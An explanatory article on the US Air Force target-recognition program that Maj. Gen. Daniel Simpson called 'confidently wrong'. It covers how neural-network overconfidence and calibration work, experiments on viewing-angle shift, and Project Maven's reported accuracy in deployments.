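# The US Air Force target-recognition AI that was 90% confident and 25% right: Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson's 2021 remarks

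## What Simpson said, and what is known about the test

In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental AI program that picks out military targets in sensor data. The program had done well under one set of conditions. When given data from a different sensor at a different angle, it was right about 25% of the time, but its stated confidence was 90%. Simpson called it "confidently wrong". His remarks became widely known through *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a short article on the military news site Defense One, and journalists were still repeating the two numbers in 2026.

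Nearly everything outsiders know about the test comes from that article. It is about ten paragraphs long and contains five sentences in Simpson's own words. The rest is paraphrase, background and the reporter's comment, and later accounts have often not distinguished between them.

### Target recognition, accuracy and confidence

Target recognition software finds and labels military objects, such as missile launchers or tanks, in photographs, video or radar returns from satellites, aircraft and drones. Armed forces want it because their sensors produce far more material than analysts have time to look at. Programs differ in how finely they classify objects. *The Battle with Data*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, gives the example of one system that identifies a particular type of aircraft or version of a vehicle, and another that only separates vehicles from aircraft.

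Older military automation, such as the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, follows rules that engineers wrote. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that when such a system goes wrong, engineers can trace which input led to which output. Developers instead train a machine-learning system on a large set of images that people have labelled as showing a launcher, a truck, or nothing of interest. The software predicts a label for each image, compares it with the human label, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly closer. After many rounds, those numbers capture whatever visual patterns separate launchers from trucks in that set of images. No one tells the program what a launcher is, or that it is still a launcher when seen from above.

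A program of this kind usually gives each answer as a label with a confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the label being correct. Accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct, and someone has to measure it by checking the answers against the truth. In a well-calibrated system the two agree, so about nine in ten answers given at 90% confidence are right.

During an operation, the confidence figure may be all that operators have to judge an identification by. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College publication, points out that they may not be certain in the moment whether a machine's identification is accurate, although in principle they can verify it later and retrain the model if it proves faulty. *Prediction Machines*, a U.S. Air Force Academy course text, suggests that high confidence in a wrong answer is perhaps the biggest weakness of such software.

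Two more terms recur in discussions of Simpson's story. Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail when conditions fall outside the narrow range its developers built it for. Nurkin and Konaev (2022), in *Eye to eye in AI*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, treat brittleness as a major limitation of military AI because systems perform well in stable simulations and training settings but struggle when the inputs change.

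### The account in Defense One

According to Defense One, the program performed well when conditions were perfect, but a "subtle tweak" made its performance drop sharply. In the article's paraphrase, the program's first data came from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant and was searching for one surface-to-surface missile. The program then received data from a second sensor, which was searching for several missiles from nearly straight above.

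"What a surprise: the algorithm did not perform well," Simpson said, adding that it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The first remark sounds dry, as if he had expected the failure. The 25 percent is a round figure given in speech, hedged with both "maybe" and "about", rather than a measurement with a known margin of error.

The reporter's word "subtle" understates the change, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. From the side, a missile on its launcher has a recognisable profile, with wheels underneath and a shadow beyond, but from above it looks more like a long thin rectangle. A person who knows what the object is can easily recognise it from either angle, but a program trained only on slanting views may detect little in the new image that matches the old ones. Because the three changes came together, nobody can tell from the account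 which of them reduced accuracy the most.

The article then presents the result as a case of "brittle AI". It quotes a definition from Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, who traces brittleness to training data with too much of one vantage point and too little of others. Simpson may well have agreed, but he doesn't use the word "brittle" in any of the quoted sentences.

The program's confidence worried Simpson more than its low accuracy. "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time," he said, "so it was confidently wrong." When a program misidentifies an unfamiliar image, low reported confidence gives its operator a reason to look again, whereas 90% confidence gives the operator a reason to move on.

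Simpson blamed the data rather than the algorithm, saying "we fed it the wrong training data." This is the closest the article comes to explaining how the test worked. It uses "fed" for both batches of data, which could describe either training or testing. The natural reading is that the program was trained on the slanting views and then tested on the overhead ones. Simpson's remark about training data supports this reading, but the article does not say so explicitly. Narrow training data would explain the program's low accuracy on overhead images. It less clearly explains the high confidence, since a different program with the same gap in its training might have reported low confidence.

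According to the article's paraphrase, Simpson did not see results like these as a reason for the Air Force to give up on target-recognition AI. The next two sentences are unattributed and seem to be the reporter's own comments. The first calls the episode a reminder of how vulnerable AI can be to data spoofing, in which an adversary deliberately supplies misleading input. The second says that AI, like people, can be overconfident. The point about spoofing goes beyond the story, which mentions no adversary and in which the change of sensor was enough to cause the failure.

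The reporter had some reason to connect the two. A year earlier, FlightGlobal (2020) had covered the Air Force's worries about spoofing and quoted Will Roper, then the service's head of acquisition, on what happens when an AI encounters something new, "whether intentionally or unintentionally". Roper said the system has to make a choice and, unlike a person, cannot tell that the choice is "shallow or forced". On that view, enemy deception and an unfamiliar camera angle expose the same weakness. The argument is reasonable, but it comes from Roper and the reporter, and the article does not attribute it to Simpson.

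The same goes for the article's passage on synthetic training data, meaning artificially generated images or sensor readings. The reporter explains that makers of driverless cars can collect more pictures of pedestrians and streetlights, but pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are hard to come by, so researchers have begun to rely on artificial ones. Nothing in the article suggests that the developers of Simpson's program used synthetic data, or that Simpson proposed it as the remedy.

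### Where and when Simpson spoke

Defense One says that Simpson spoke "on Monday" and names no event. That was probably 6 December 2021, the last Monday before Sunday 12 December, when readers were discussing the article in the comments under Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* (2021), a post on a technology news forum. Air Force Magazine also listed the article in a news digest that appeared after the House of Representatives passed the annual defence bill on 7 December.

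On that Monday Simpson was on a public stage. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *DIA at DoDIIS* (2021) reports that he gave prepared remarks on the opening day of the Department of Defense Intelligence Information System Worldwide Conference in Phoenix, Arizona. DoDIIS, as people in the field call it, is a large annual meeting on information technology for the US intelligence agencies, and the 2021 conference was the first in person since 2019. A photograph by an agency photographer, Scrinopskie (2021), in *Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, USAF Delivers Remarks at DoDIIS21*, shows Simpson speaking at a plenary session on the same date. (Its catalogue entry gives the location as "DC", which is probably a slip.)

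So Simpson very likely told the story at the conference, but this is an inference. The Defense Intelligence Agency says only that his remarks focused on the threat of a rising China, and mentions neither an algorithm nor a test. An anecdote about target recognition could easily fit into a speech about competition with China, but Simpson could also have told it to reporters afterwards, or somewhere else that day. Anyone who wanted to know what he said immediately before and after the quoted sentences would have to start with the agency's two recordings of the first day, *DoDIIS Worldwide Day 1, Part 1* (2021) and *DoDIIS Worldwide Day 1, Part 2* (2021), which together last just under three hours and have no transcripts.

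According to his U.S. Air Force biography, Simpson, a career intelligence officer, was Assistant Deputy Chief of Staff for Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance from August 2020 to October 2023. He was responsible for policy and oversight across the service's intelligence work, the development of more than 73,000 personnel and a yearly budget portfolio of $14 billion. Someone in that job would be well placed to hear about a failed test and had no evident motive to make the Air Force's own software look worse than it was. But a general with so large a portfolio would normally learn of such a test from a briefing, and briefings tend to reduce an experiment to one or two memorable figures.

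### What remains unknown

The Defense One article names neither the programme nor the developer. Nothing in it ties the test to Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known effort to apply machine learning to drone and satellite imagery. It gives no date for the test beyond calling it "recent". It also does not say what kinds of sensor were involved, which is a serious gap because switching between similar cameras would change the images only mildly, while switching from a camera to a radar would give the program an entirely different kind of image.

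The number of images is also missing. If the program gave twenty answers and got five right, sampling error means its true accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 49%. That whole range is far below 90%, so even a small test would support the broad point about overconfidence, though the program's true accuracy might not be close to 25%.

It is also unclear what counted as a correct answer, a question Slashdot commenters raised within hours. One suspected that the program had rightly judged that the new images did not match what it had learned to find, a single missile at a slant, and that the testers had marked this as an error. Another assumed that only some images contained launchers and that most of the program's claimed detections were false alarms. Both were guessing, but the meaning of the 25% figure depends on what was measured. If each overhead image held four missiles, and a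 program built to find a single missile correctly marked one of them every time, it would have found 25% of the missiles without a false identification, and its 90% confidence in those identifications would have been slightly too low. Simpson's phrase "confidently wrong" makes this reading unlikely, since it implies that the program's answers were wrong, but the article gives no definition that would rule it out.

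The 90% figure is also ambiguous. "Confident that it was right 90 percent of the time" might mean that the program's average confidence was 90%, or that in 90% of cases its confidence passed a threshold the testers considered high. The headline's "90% success rate" suggests a third reading, that 90% was the program's forecast of its own overall performance. The first reading is the most common and allows a direct comparison with the 25%. Under the second, the gap between confidence and accuracy could be larger or smaller than it looks, depending on the threshold.

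There is no figure for the program's accuracy under the original conditions. The article says only that it "performed well", so we don't know how far its accuracy fell to reach 25%.

### How retellings changed the story

Several outlets filled these gaps by accident. *AI is rubbish at killing people* (2021), from the technology news site Fudzilla, attributes to Simpson the reporter's description of the program as a good example of brittle AI. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes the missile as surface-to-air, probably because the original article later mentions Chinese and Russian surface-to-air missiles as an example of something hard to photograph. HotHardware's article also says that the algorithm "displayed a 90% confidence interval in its choices", but a confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how far off it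 could be, like the 9% to 49% above, rather than a probability that a program assigns to its own answer.

The most consequential mistake is on a page from UNDEF, Argentina's defence university. *Problemas en reconocimiento de blancos por parte de la inteligencia artificial* reprints the English article in full, under a Spanish summary which says that performance was 90% in good conditions and fell to 25% in less clear ones. The summary uses the program's confidence to fill in the missing figure for its earlier accuracy. This makes the test look like an ordinary case of software working less well in difficult conditions, and leaves out the program's misplaced confidence, which worried Simpson most.

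A more recent account makes the test sound closer to combat. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Military Times article that Air Force Times also carried, says Simpson "told Defense One" that the program scored roughly 25% "in real conditions". The original article describes an experimental program in a test, does not say where the test took place, and does not present the remarks as an interview.

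## How a system can be confident and wrong: theory and controlled experiments

The program's high confidence depends on how the software turns an image into a probability, so the narrow training data that Simpson blamed does not fully explain it. Defense One did not report what kind of software the Air Force tested, but by 2021 most image-recognition programs were neural networks, and ordinary training does nothing to make a neural network less confident about unfamiliar images.

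### From scores to probabilities

A neural network that recognises objects computes a score for each label on its list. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. With n labels and scores z₁ to zₙ, the probability of label k is:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Taking exponentials makes every number positive, and dividing by their sum makes the results add up to 1. The program's answer is the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Suppose the scores for "launcher", "truck" and "nothing of interest" are 4, 1.5 and 0.5. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6. The program's answer is therefore "launcher", with a confidence of 54.6 / 60.7, or 0.90.

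The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so scores of −4, −6.5 and −7.5 also give 0.90, even though every label now scores far lower. Softmax always divides the full probability among the listed labels, so an image that resembles none of them can still get a high probability for one label if it scores a few points above the rest. The label "nothing of interest" offers limited protection, because the network learned it from examples too, such as empty ground seen at a slant.

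Training usually reduces a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The penalty is 0.105 for a probability of 0.90 and 0.010 for a probability of 0.99. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that a network that already labels nearly all its training images correctly can therefore still lower the penalty by becoming more confident. In theory the average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true ones, but that average covers only images like those in the training set. If the training set contains no overhead views, a confident mistake on one adds nothing to the penalty.

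The problem is worse for ReLU networks, a common family whose units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Once an input is far enough from the training data, their scores change in a straight line as it moves farther away, and the differences between scores usually keep growing. Doubling the scores in the example to 8, 3 and 1 raises the confidence from 0.90 to 0.99. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that such networks almost always give high-confidence answers at great distances. An overhead photograph of a missile may not be that far from the training data, so the result doesn't predict the confidence in Simpson's test. But it does mean that confidence can't be relied on to fall by itself as images become stranger.

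### Measuring the gap

To measure how well a program is calibrated, testers sort its answers into bins by confidence and compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average of those differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

In the simplest example that fits Simpson's remarks, a system makes 100 detections, each with a confidence of 0.90, and 25 are correct. Simpson gave no such breakdown. All the detections fall into one confidence bin, and the calibration error is |0.25 − 0.90|, or 65 percentage points. An operator who trusts these scores expects 10 errors but gets 75. A rule that accepts every detection with confidence above 0.80 filters out none of the errors.

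The Brier score is the average squared difference between each confidence and its outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Here it is (25 × 0.1² + 75 × 0.9²) / 100, or 0.61. A system with the same 25 correct answers that reported 0.25 each time would score 0.19, and even one that always reported 0.50 would score 0.25. The system reporting 0.25 is no better at finding missiles, but its operator would know not to rely on it, and the 0.80 rule would reject all 100 detections.

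### Three changes in one test

The new sensor, the new angle and the extra missiles could each have made Simpson's program less accurate. The sensor may have changed the sharpness and noise of the images. The extra missiles changed the task, since a program built to find one object per image may treat neighbouring missiles as one or stop after finding the first.

Three factors, each with an old and a new setting, give eight possible combinations. The account covers two of them, all old and all new. To measure the effect of each change, testers would have to make it alone and then in combination with the others, because the effects may not add up. A program might work at a steep angle with a familiar camera but fail at the same angle with a new one. The background may also have changed, but the account doesn't mention it.

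Defense One takes its definition of brittleness from a 2020 report by Missy Cummings, whose examples are driverless cars and medical scans. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) uses a similar definition but argues that deep neural networks are not certain to perform well under familiar conditions or poorly under unfamiliar ones. If so, a good result under familiar conditions is weaker evidence than the word "brittle" suggests.

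Defense One mentions that foreign missiles are difficult to photograph, and that armed forces may hold a lot of one type of data, such as overhead imagery, but very little of types that had no use on the battlefield. The second point fits Simpson's case badly, because his program failed on the near-vertical views. Perhaps the developers had few overhead images of that missile from that sensor.

Training takes a large number of images in any case. For radar, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, list what a training set has to cover: every direction around the vehicle in small steps, different sensors and ground surfaces, turrets and doors in different positions, and fuel tanks on or off. They consider it infeasible to measure all the combinations. For *ATRNet-STAR*, a project at China's National University of Defense Technology,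 Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) spent nearly two years on even a partial set, covering 40 types of civilian vehicle. A contractor recorded the vehicles by flying a radar drone around them at several heights, which nobody can arrange with an adversary's launchers.

### Experiments that changed one thing at a time

In *SpaceNet MVOI* (2019), Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of viewing angle. They used 27 views of the same 665 square kilometres around Atlanta, taken by one satellite in a five-minute pass, at angles from 7.8° to 54° from vertical. The sensor, buildings and weather stayed the same. They trained networks to outline buildings from some angles and tested them on others, in parts of the area left out of training. They measured performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of detections that were real buildings with the share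 of real buildings detected. One network, TernausNet, scored as follows.

| Test view | Trained on near-overhead views | Trained on oblique views | Trained on very oblique views | Trained on all views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-overhead (up to 25°) | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Oblique (25° to 40°) | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Very oblique (40° and more) | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

The closest match to Simpson's change of angle is the network trained on very oblique images. It scored 0.27 on those images but only 0.13 on nearly overhead ones, even though buildings are much easier to outline from overhead. Oblique satellite images are also blurrier, so Weir and colleagues reduced every image to the same resolution and repeated the all-angle test. The average score fell only from 0.43 to 0.41. However, the network was looking for buildings rather than missiles, and part of the difficulty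 was specific to that task, since it had to place each outline on the ground even when a tall building appeared to lean across the image.

Researchers on radar recognition have long relied on MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles that the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released in the 1990s. In the standard test, they train a network on images taken at 17° below the horizontal and test it on images taken at 15°. Accuracy is now about 99%, but the angles differ by only two degrees and most of the public images come from the same grassy site. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a modern network on the thin frame of ground that remained. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

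For larger changes of angle, Shaya used ATRNet-STAR, the Chinese set, which has images at 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. Every network trained on 230 images per vehicle type, whatever the mix of angles, so none had more data than the others. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. In the case most like Simpson's, a network trained at 15°, a low slant, fell from 88% accuracy to 22.4% when it was tested at 60°. The resemblance to Simpson's 25% is partly luck, because Shaya's networks chose among 40 vehicle types and nobody has said how many labels the Air Force program had.

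Changing the location similarly reduced accuracy. After training on images from sandstone and bare soil, Shaya's network was right 96.8% of the time on new images from those scenes, but only 22.8% among factories, city streets and woodland. Hiding the background raised accuracy in the unfamiliar scenes to 30.8%, so the network had been relying on the background as well as the vehicle, and unfamiliar backgrounds caused some of its errors. If Simpson's two sensors also recorded different places, the change of location may have contributed to his result.

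### What happens to the confidence

None of those experiments measured calibration. Shaya describes the errors as confident misidentifications, but the published results cover which label the network chose, not how much probability it gave that label. The evidence on confidence comes mainly from everyday images.

Guo and colleagues found that networks were overconfident even on images of the same kind as their training data. Calibration error was typically between 4 and 10 percentage points. The highest error was 16.5 points, for a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories. A much older five-layer network had an error of 4.9 points on the same task. Larger networks tended to be more accurate but worse calibrated, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have established the cause.

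In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues then took networks trained on clean photographs and tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased. For an ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the median calibration error across the distorted sets was 12.7 points, and in a quarter of them it was 28.8 points or more. The researchers also tested networks trained on handwritten digits on images that contained no digits. Most methods still produced high-confidence answers, and the paper calls them "confidently wrong", the phrase that Simpson used two years later.

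### How ordinary Simpson's result looks

The loss of accuracy looks ordinary. In the radar experiments, a large change of angle alone reduced a good network's accuracy to about 25%, even with the same sensor and one vehicle per image. Simpson's program faced changes in angle, sensor and number of targets per image, so it would have been more surprising if it had kept working.

Overconfidence on unfamiliar images is ordinary too, but a gap of 65 points is well above the usual figures in the calibration studies. I expect much of the difference comes from the severity of the change. Blur leaves an object's shape and viewpoint intact, whereas both changed for Simpson's program. The gap could have opened without any rise in confidence. If the program was about 90% accurate and 90% confident on slanting views, its confidence only had to stay the same while its accuracy fell to 25%. Nobody has published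 the original accuracy, and none of these experiments measured confidence for military vehicles seen from a new angle, so the size of the gap is plausible but not known to be typical.

### Remedies and how much they helped

Wider training data helped most when it included the test conditions. In the Atlanta experiment, training on all angles instead of only very oblique ones raised the near-overhead score from 0.13 to 0.62. It did little for very oblique views, which were hard even for a network trained only on them. Shaya found that variety alone was not enough. With the number of images fixed, networks tested 15° from their nearest training angle scored 57.9% after training at one angle and 56.3% after training at three. Shaya did not test whether more images at every angle would change that.

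Adding training images from a new angle for only some vehicles can make a network worse at recognizing the others from that angle. Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and of another ten at 15° only. At 60°, its accuracy on those ten was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had training images at 60°. It labeled 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30 vehicles, apparently because it had learned to associate steep views with those 30. An air force that has plenty of overhead images of its own launchers and none of an adversary's could have the same problem.

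Foundation models, which are pre-trained on many unlabelled remote-sensing images and then adapted to a particular task, have not solved this. One of them, SARATR-X, learned from about 180,000 radar images but scored 16.8% in Shaya's test on new scenes, below the 22.8% of a network pre-trained on ordinary photographs. The official ATRNet-STAR results reverse that order, with SARATR-X at 19.5% and the other network at 16.5%, so the two sets of results don't establish which is better. Liu and colleagues found foundation models effective across their wider benchmark, but concluded that changes of angle and scene remain difficult for current methods.

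Synthetic images have a better record, at least when the simulations closely match the measured images. In 2019 the Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE, which according to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) has about 1,300 pairs of measured and simulated radar images. Camus and colleagues report that another team trained on the simulated images alone and reached almost 95% accuracy on the measured ones, but that the result fell to 66% in a slightly less favourable test. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) explains why SAMPLE is so favourable. Its simulations use 3D models of the actual vehicles in the measured images, and its creators shifted the measured images so that the vehicles lined up with the simulated ones. Developers who have never had access to a missile cannot model the actual missile or line up measured images of it with simulated ones.

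Camus and colleagues therefore trained only on simulated images, made from generic 3D models found on the internet. With two different radar simulators they reached 80.6% and 86.4% accuracy on measured MSTAR images, and 87.9% with both together. In a follow-up, *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy depended heavily on how the ground was simulated. It was 78% when the simulation left out radar reflections between vehicle and ground, and 87% when it varied the roughness of the ground. Both studies trained at 16° to 18° and tested at 15°, so they show that simulation can replace measurements from a known sensor at nearly the same angle. But a simulator can produce any angle, and Salsa made 21,600 images in under ten minutes, so developers who knew that a steep view was coming could have prepared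 for it.

Recalibration changes a model's confidence but not its answers. In the simplest method, temperature scaling, developers divide all the scores by one number before applying softmax, choosing the number that makes the probabilities best fit a set of images they have set aside. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the calibration error of their worst network from 16.5 points to 1.3. They assumed, however, that the set-aside images and the test images came from the same source.

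A new sensor violates that assumption. If 0.90 was the right confidence for the slanting views, recalibrating on those views would leave it unchanged, and the program would still report 0.90 for overhead images. To find the right correction, developers need labelled images from the new sensor, which they could also use for training. Even then, in the example of 100 detections, lowering every confidence to 0.25 would warn the operator without showing which 25 answers were correct.

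In the experiments of Ovadia and colleagues, recalibration on clean photographs helped with mild distortions but less with strong ones. It cut the median calibration error from 12.7 points to 4.9, but in a quarter of the distorted sets the error was still 18 points or more. On a set of online advertising data it made calibration slightly worse. Averaging the probabilities of ten separately trained networks worked better on the photographs. The median error was 3.7 points, and a quarter of the sets had errors of 11 points or more. Five networks gave most of the benefit. The networks' predictions tend to be similar for familiar images and to differ for strange ones, which lowers the average confidence on the strange images.

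Other methods are designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs directly. Hein and colleagues also trained on artificial inputs far from the real data and penalised high confidence on them, which reduced overconfidence on such inputs without increasing errors on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the list of labels and proves that this class receives nearly all the probability when an input is far enough from the training data. The proof covers only extreme distances, so it does not guarantee low confidence for a launcher seen from above.

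Shaya proposes a simpler check that works with the existing network. Operators normally know their sensor's angle, so software can compare it with the training angles for each candidate vehicle and send the image to an analyst when the difference is large. In Simpson's test, this rule could have raised a warning before the program processed any overhead images. It would not catch a change of scene, which reduced the accuracy of Shaya's network about as much as the largest change of angle did.

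## How military recognition systems have performed in use and in official tests

Military recognition software in the field has lost accuracy in much the same way as the laboratory networks. Most of the public evidence concerns Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in April 2017 to find objects in drone video. The name now covers both the recognition models and Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir. The platform shows the models' labels on a map alongside other intelligence and lets officers choose targets. Figures on the platform's performance are weak evidence of how often the models are right.

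Almost all the accuracy figures come from one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, whose book *Project Maven* appeared in 2026. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, notes that Maven's budget is secret and that the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Manson worked around this by conducting hundreds of interviews, so the figures depend on what insiders remembered and chose to share. When several articles give the same number, they are usually repeating Manson.

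### Maven's early record

Maven's first product labelled objects in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. According to Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites Defense One, the product identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began in December 2017. The article does not describe how accuracy was measured.

Manson's account of the same period is much less flattering. The first users were special operations troops in Somalia, and they soon stopped using the software. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software examined each video frame separately, so a label flickered on and off as the model recognised an object in one frame and missed it in the next. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book, adds that the algorithms labelled clouds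 as flying school buses. Maven then sent a contractor to work alongside the troops, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

Both figures could be true. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software marks 80 of them along with 100 rocks and bushes. It has found 80% of the vehicles, but 100 of its 180 detections, or 56%, are wrong. Engineers call the share of vehicles found "recall" and the share of detections that are right "precision". Journalists may report either as "accuracy". Neither account defines its figure, and the two may not describe the same deployment, since Trajectory places Maven's debut in the Middle East.

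In Afghanistan in 2018, Maven's software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings, but it improved. Once, just before a drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the Maven team ran the same video through its software, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. That is impressively fast, but without a count of false alarms it is weak evidence of accuracy, because a program that marks too many things will also mark a shepherd quickly.

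The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from the Philippines, where models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30%, according to *Point, click, destroy*, because people appeared against thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that the models fell to "30 percent accuracy or lower" and that the objects were different too. More than one thing therefore changed at once, as in Simpson's test, but here a starting figure was reported.

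### From Afghanistan to Ukraine

The closest parallel to Simpson's story is Maven's performance after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, sent people to Wiesbaden in Germany to help find Russian forces. The corps had been practising with Maven since late 2020 in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the first exercise, according to the defence news site C4ISRNET, an algorithm had to find an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images. The tank stood in the open on the corps's base in North Carolina.

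The models did much worse in Ukraine, where their detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%, Manson told The Wire China. They had been trained mostly on images of Afghanistan and the Middle East, and they couldn't recognise tanks and other objects in snow. They also couldn't distinguish an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, which made them useless for judging whether a strike had worked.

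The Americans responded by collecting new training data. They directed satellites at Russian equipment, especially the long column of tanks on the road to Kyiv, and sent the images back to the United States. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes how companies including Microsoft and Amazon then retrained the models, sometimes working overnight. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. In 2021 and 2022 the team also narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

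Detection scores began to recover. By May the corps was frequently sending the Ukrainians the locations of possible targets. The Americans called these "points of interest" rather than "targets" because they did not want Russia to treat them as a party to the war. The corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on the record day.

Those counts are evidence that the operation as a whole had become useful, but they are weaker evidence about the models, because the platform also drew on other intelligence and people decided what to send. None of these accounts includes how many of the 267 points were correct or how high the detection scores eventually rose. Bloomberg's figure of more than 50 rounds of improvement in ten months refers to the whole platform, so it doesn't show how much the models improved.

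*Point, click, destroy* reports that long after the deployment began, Maven was producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. This suggests that the models were still poor at excluding things that weren't targets. Calculating their accuracy would require knowing how many real vehicles were there, but over ordinary countryside the false detections would probably have far outnumbered the correct ones.

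The episode supports Simpson's explanation of his own test. The models had the wrong training data, and better data made them useful again, so an early failure was a poor reason to give up on them. But the episode doesn't show that Maven was "confidently wrong". Americans for Responsible Innovation uses Ukraine as its example of a model giving confident, wrong answers in a new environment, but its account contains nothing about confidence. Manson mostly describes tanks that the models failed to recognise. If a model doesn't mark a tank, the operator sees no label or percentage, which is a different problem from a wrong label with 90% confidence.

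The repair also depended on favourable circumstances. The tanks near Kyiv stood in a long line on a road, where people could find and label them without the software's help. The United States was not fighting the war itself and could tolerate a few weeks of poor performance. Manson worries about the opening days of a war, when there may be no time to collect images of an enemy's weapons in the local landscape and retrain the software.

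People also have to notice when a system is failing. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the corps's work with Maven for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes soldiers who saw an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they knew it could do better, so they went to the developers, who improved it. The soldiers had engineers to call because the corps and its contractors were developing, testing and getting feedback on the software in 90-day cycles, timed to match the corps's exercises. Nothing in the account suggests that a drop in the software's confidence alerted the soldiers.

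### Soldiers at 84%, Maven at about 60%

The best-known figures for Maven come from Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024), a podcast episode based on Manson's reporting. People in the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank about 84% of the time, and Maven "closer to sixty percent". Experts told Manson that Maven's figure could fall as low as 30% when the image showed snow or cloud, or when the software was looking for a new type of object.

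Other outlets repeated the numbers with slight changes. The Kyiv Independent, crediting Bloomberg, mentions only snow as the cause of the drop to 30%. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Maven identified "objects" about 60% of the time, but the podcast's figure was for tanks. The model could be much better or worse at identifying other objects, such as trucks.

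The podcast leaves out most of what a reader would need to interpret the comparison, including how many images there were, whether the soldiers and the software saw the same ones, how long the soldiers had, and how often either side reported a tank that wasn't there. There is some reason to doubt the human figure in particular. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The corps may have produced the 84% figure later to fill that gap, but neither source reports this.

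A 60% result is not necessarily bad for a tool of this kind. Mark Munsell, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over most of Maven in 2023, told Bloomberg that Maven's biggest advantage was scale, since it could process many images very quickly. Software that finds six in ten tanks in images no analyst would otherwise have opened finds tanks that would have been missed. The value of those detections depends on how carefully someone checks them, and Kraus quotes one officer's description of agreeing with the algorithm "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'"

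The figures of 30% in the Philippines, 10% to 30% in Ukraine, 30% in snow and Simpson's 25% are weak evidence that recognition software has a natural floor in that range. The first three, all for Maven, come through Manson and may partly describe the same events, and nobody has shown that any two of the four measure the same thing. Together they show only that performance can drop by a large amount.

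### The latest evidence on Maven

By 2026 Maven was in use in every US combatant command, and much more public information was available about its speed than about its accuracy. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates from Palantir's growth claims that Maven has roughly 80,000 users. It reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before. It also says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives no error rate for the recognition models, one of the things readers would need to judge that claim.

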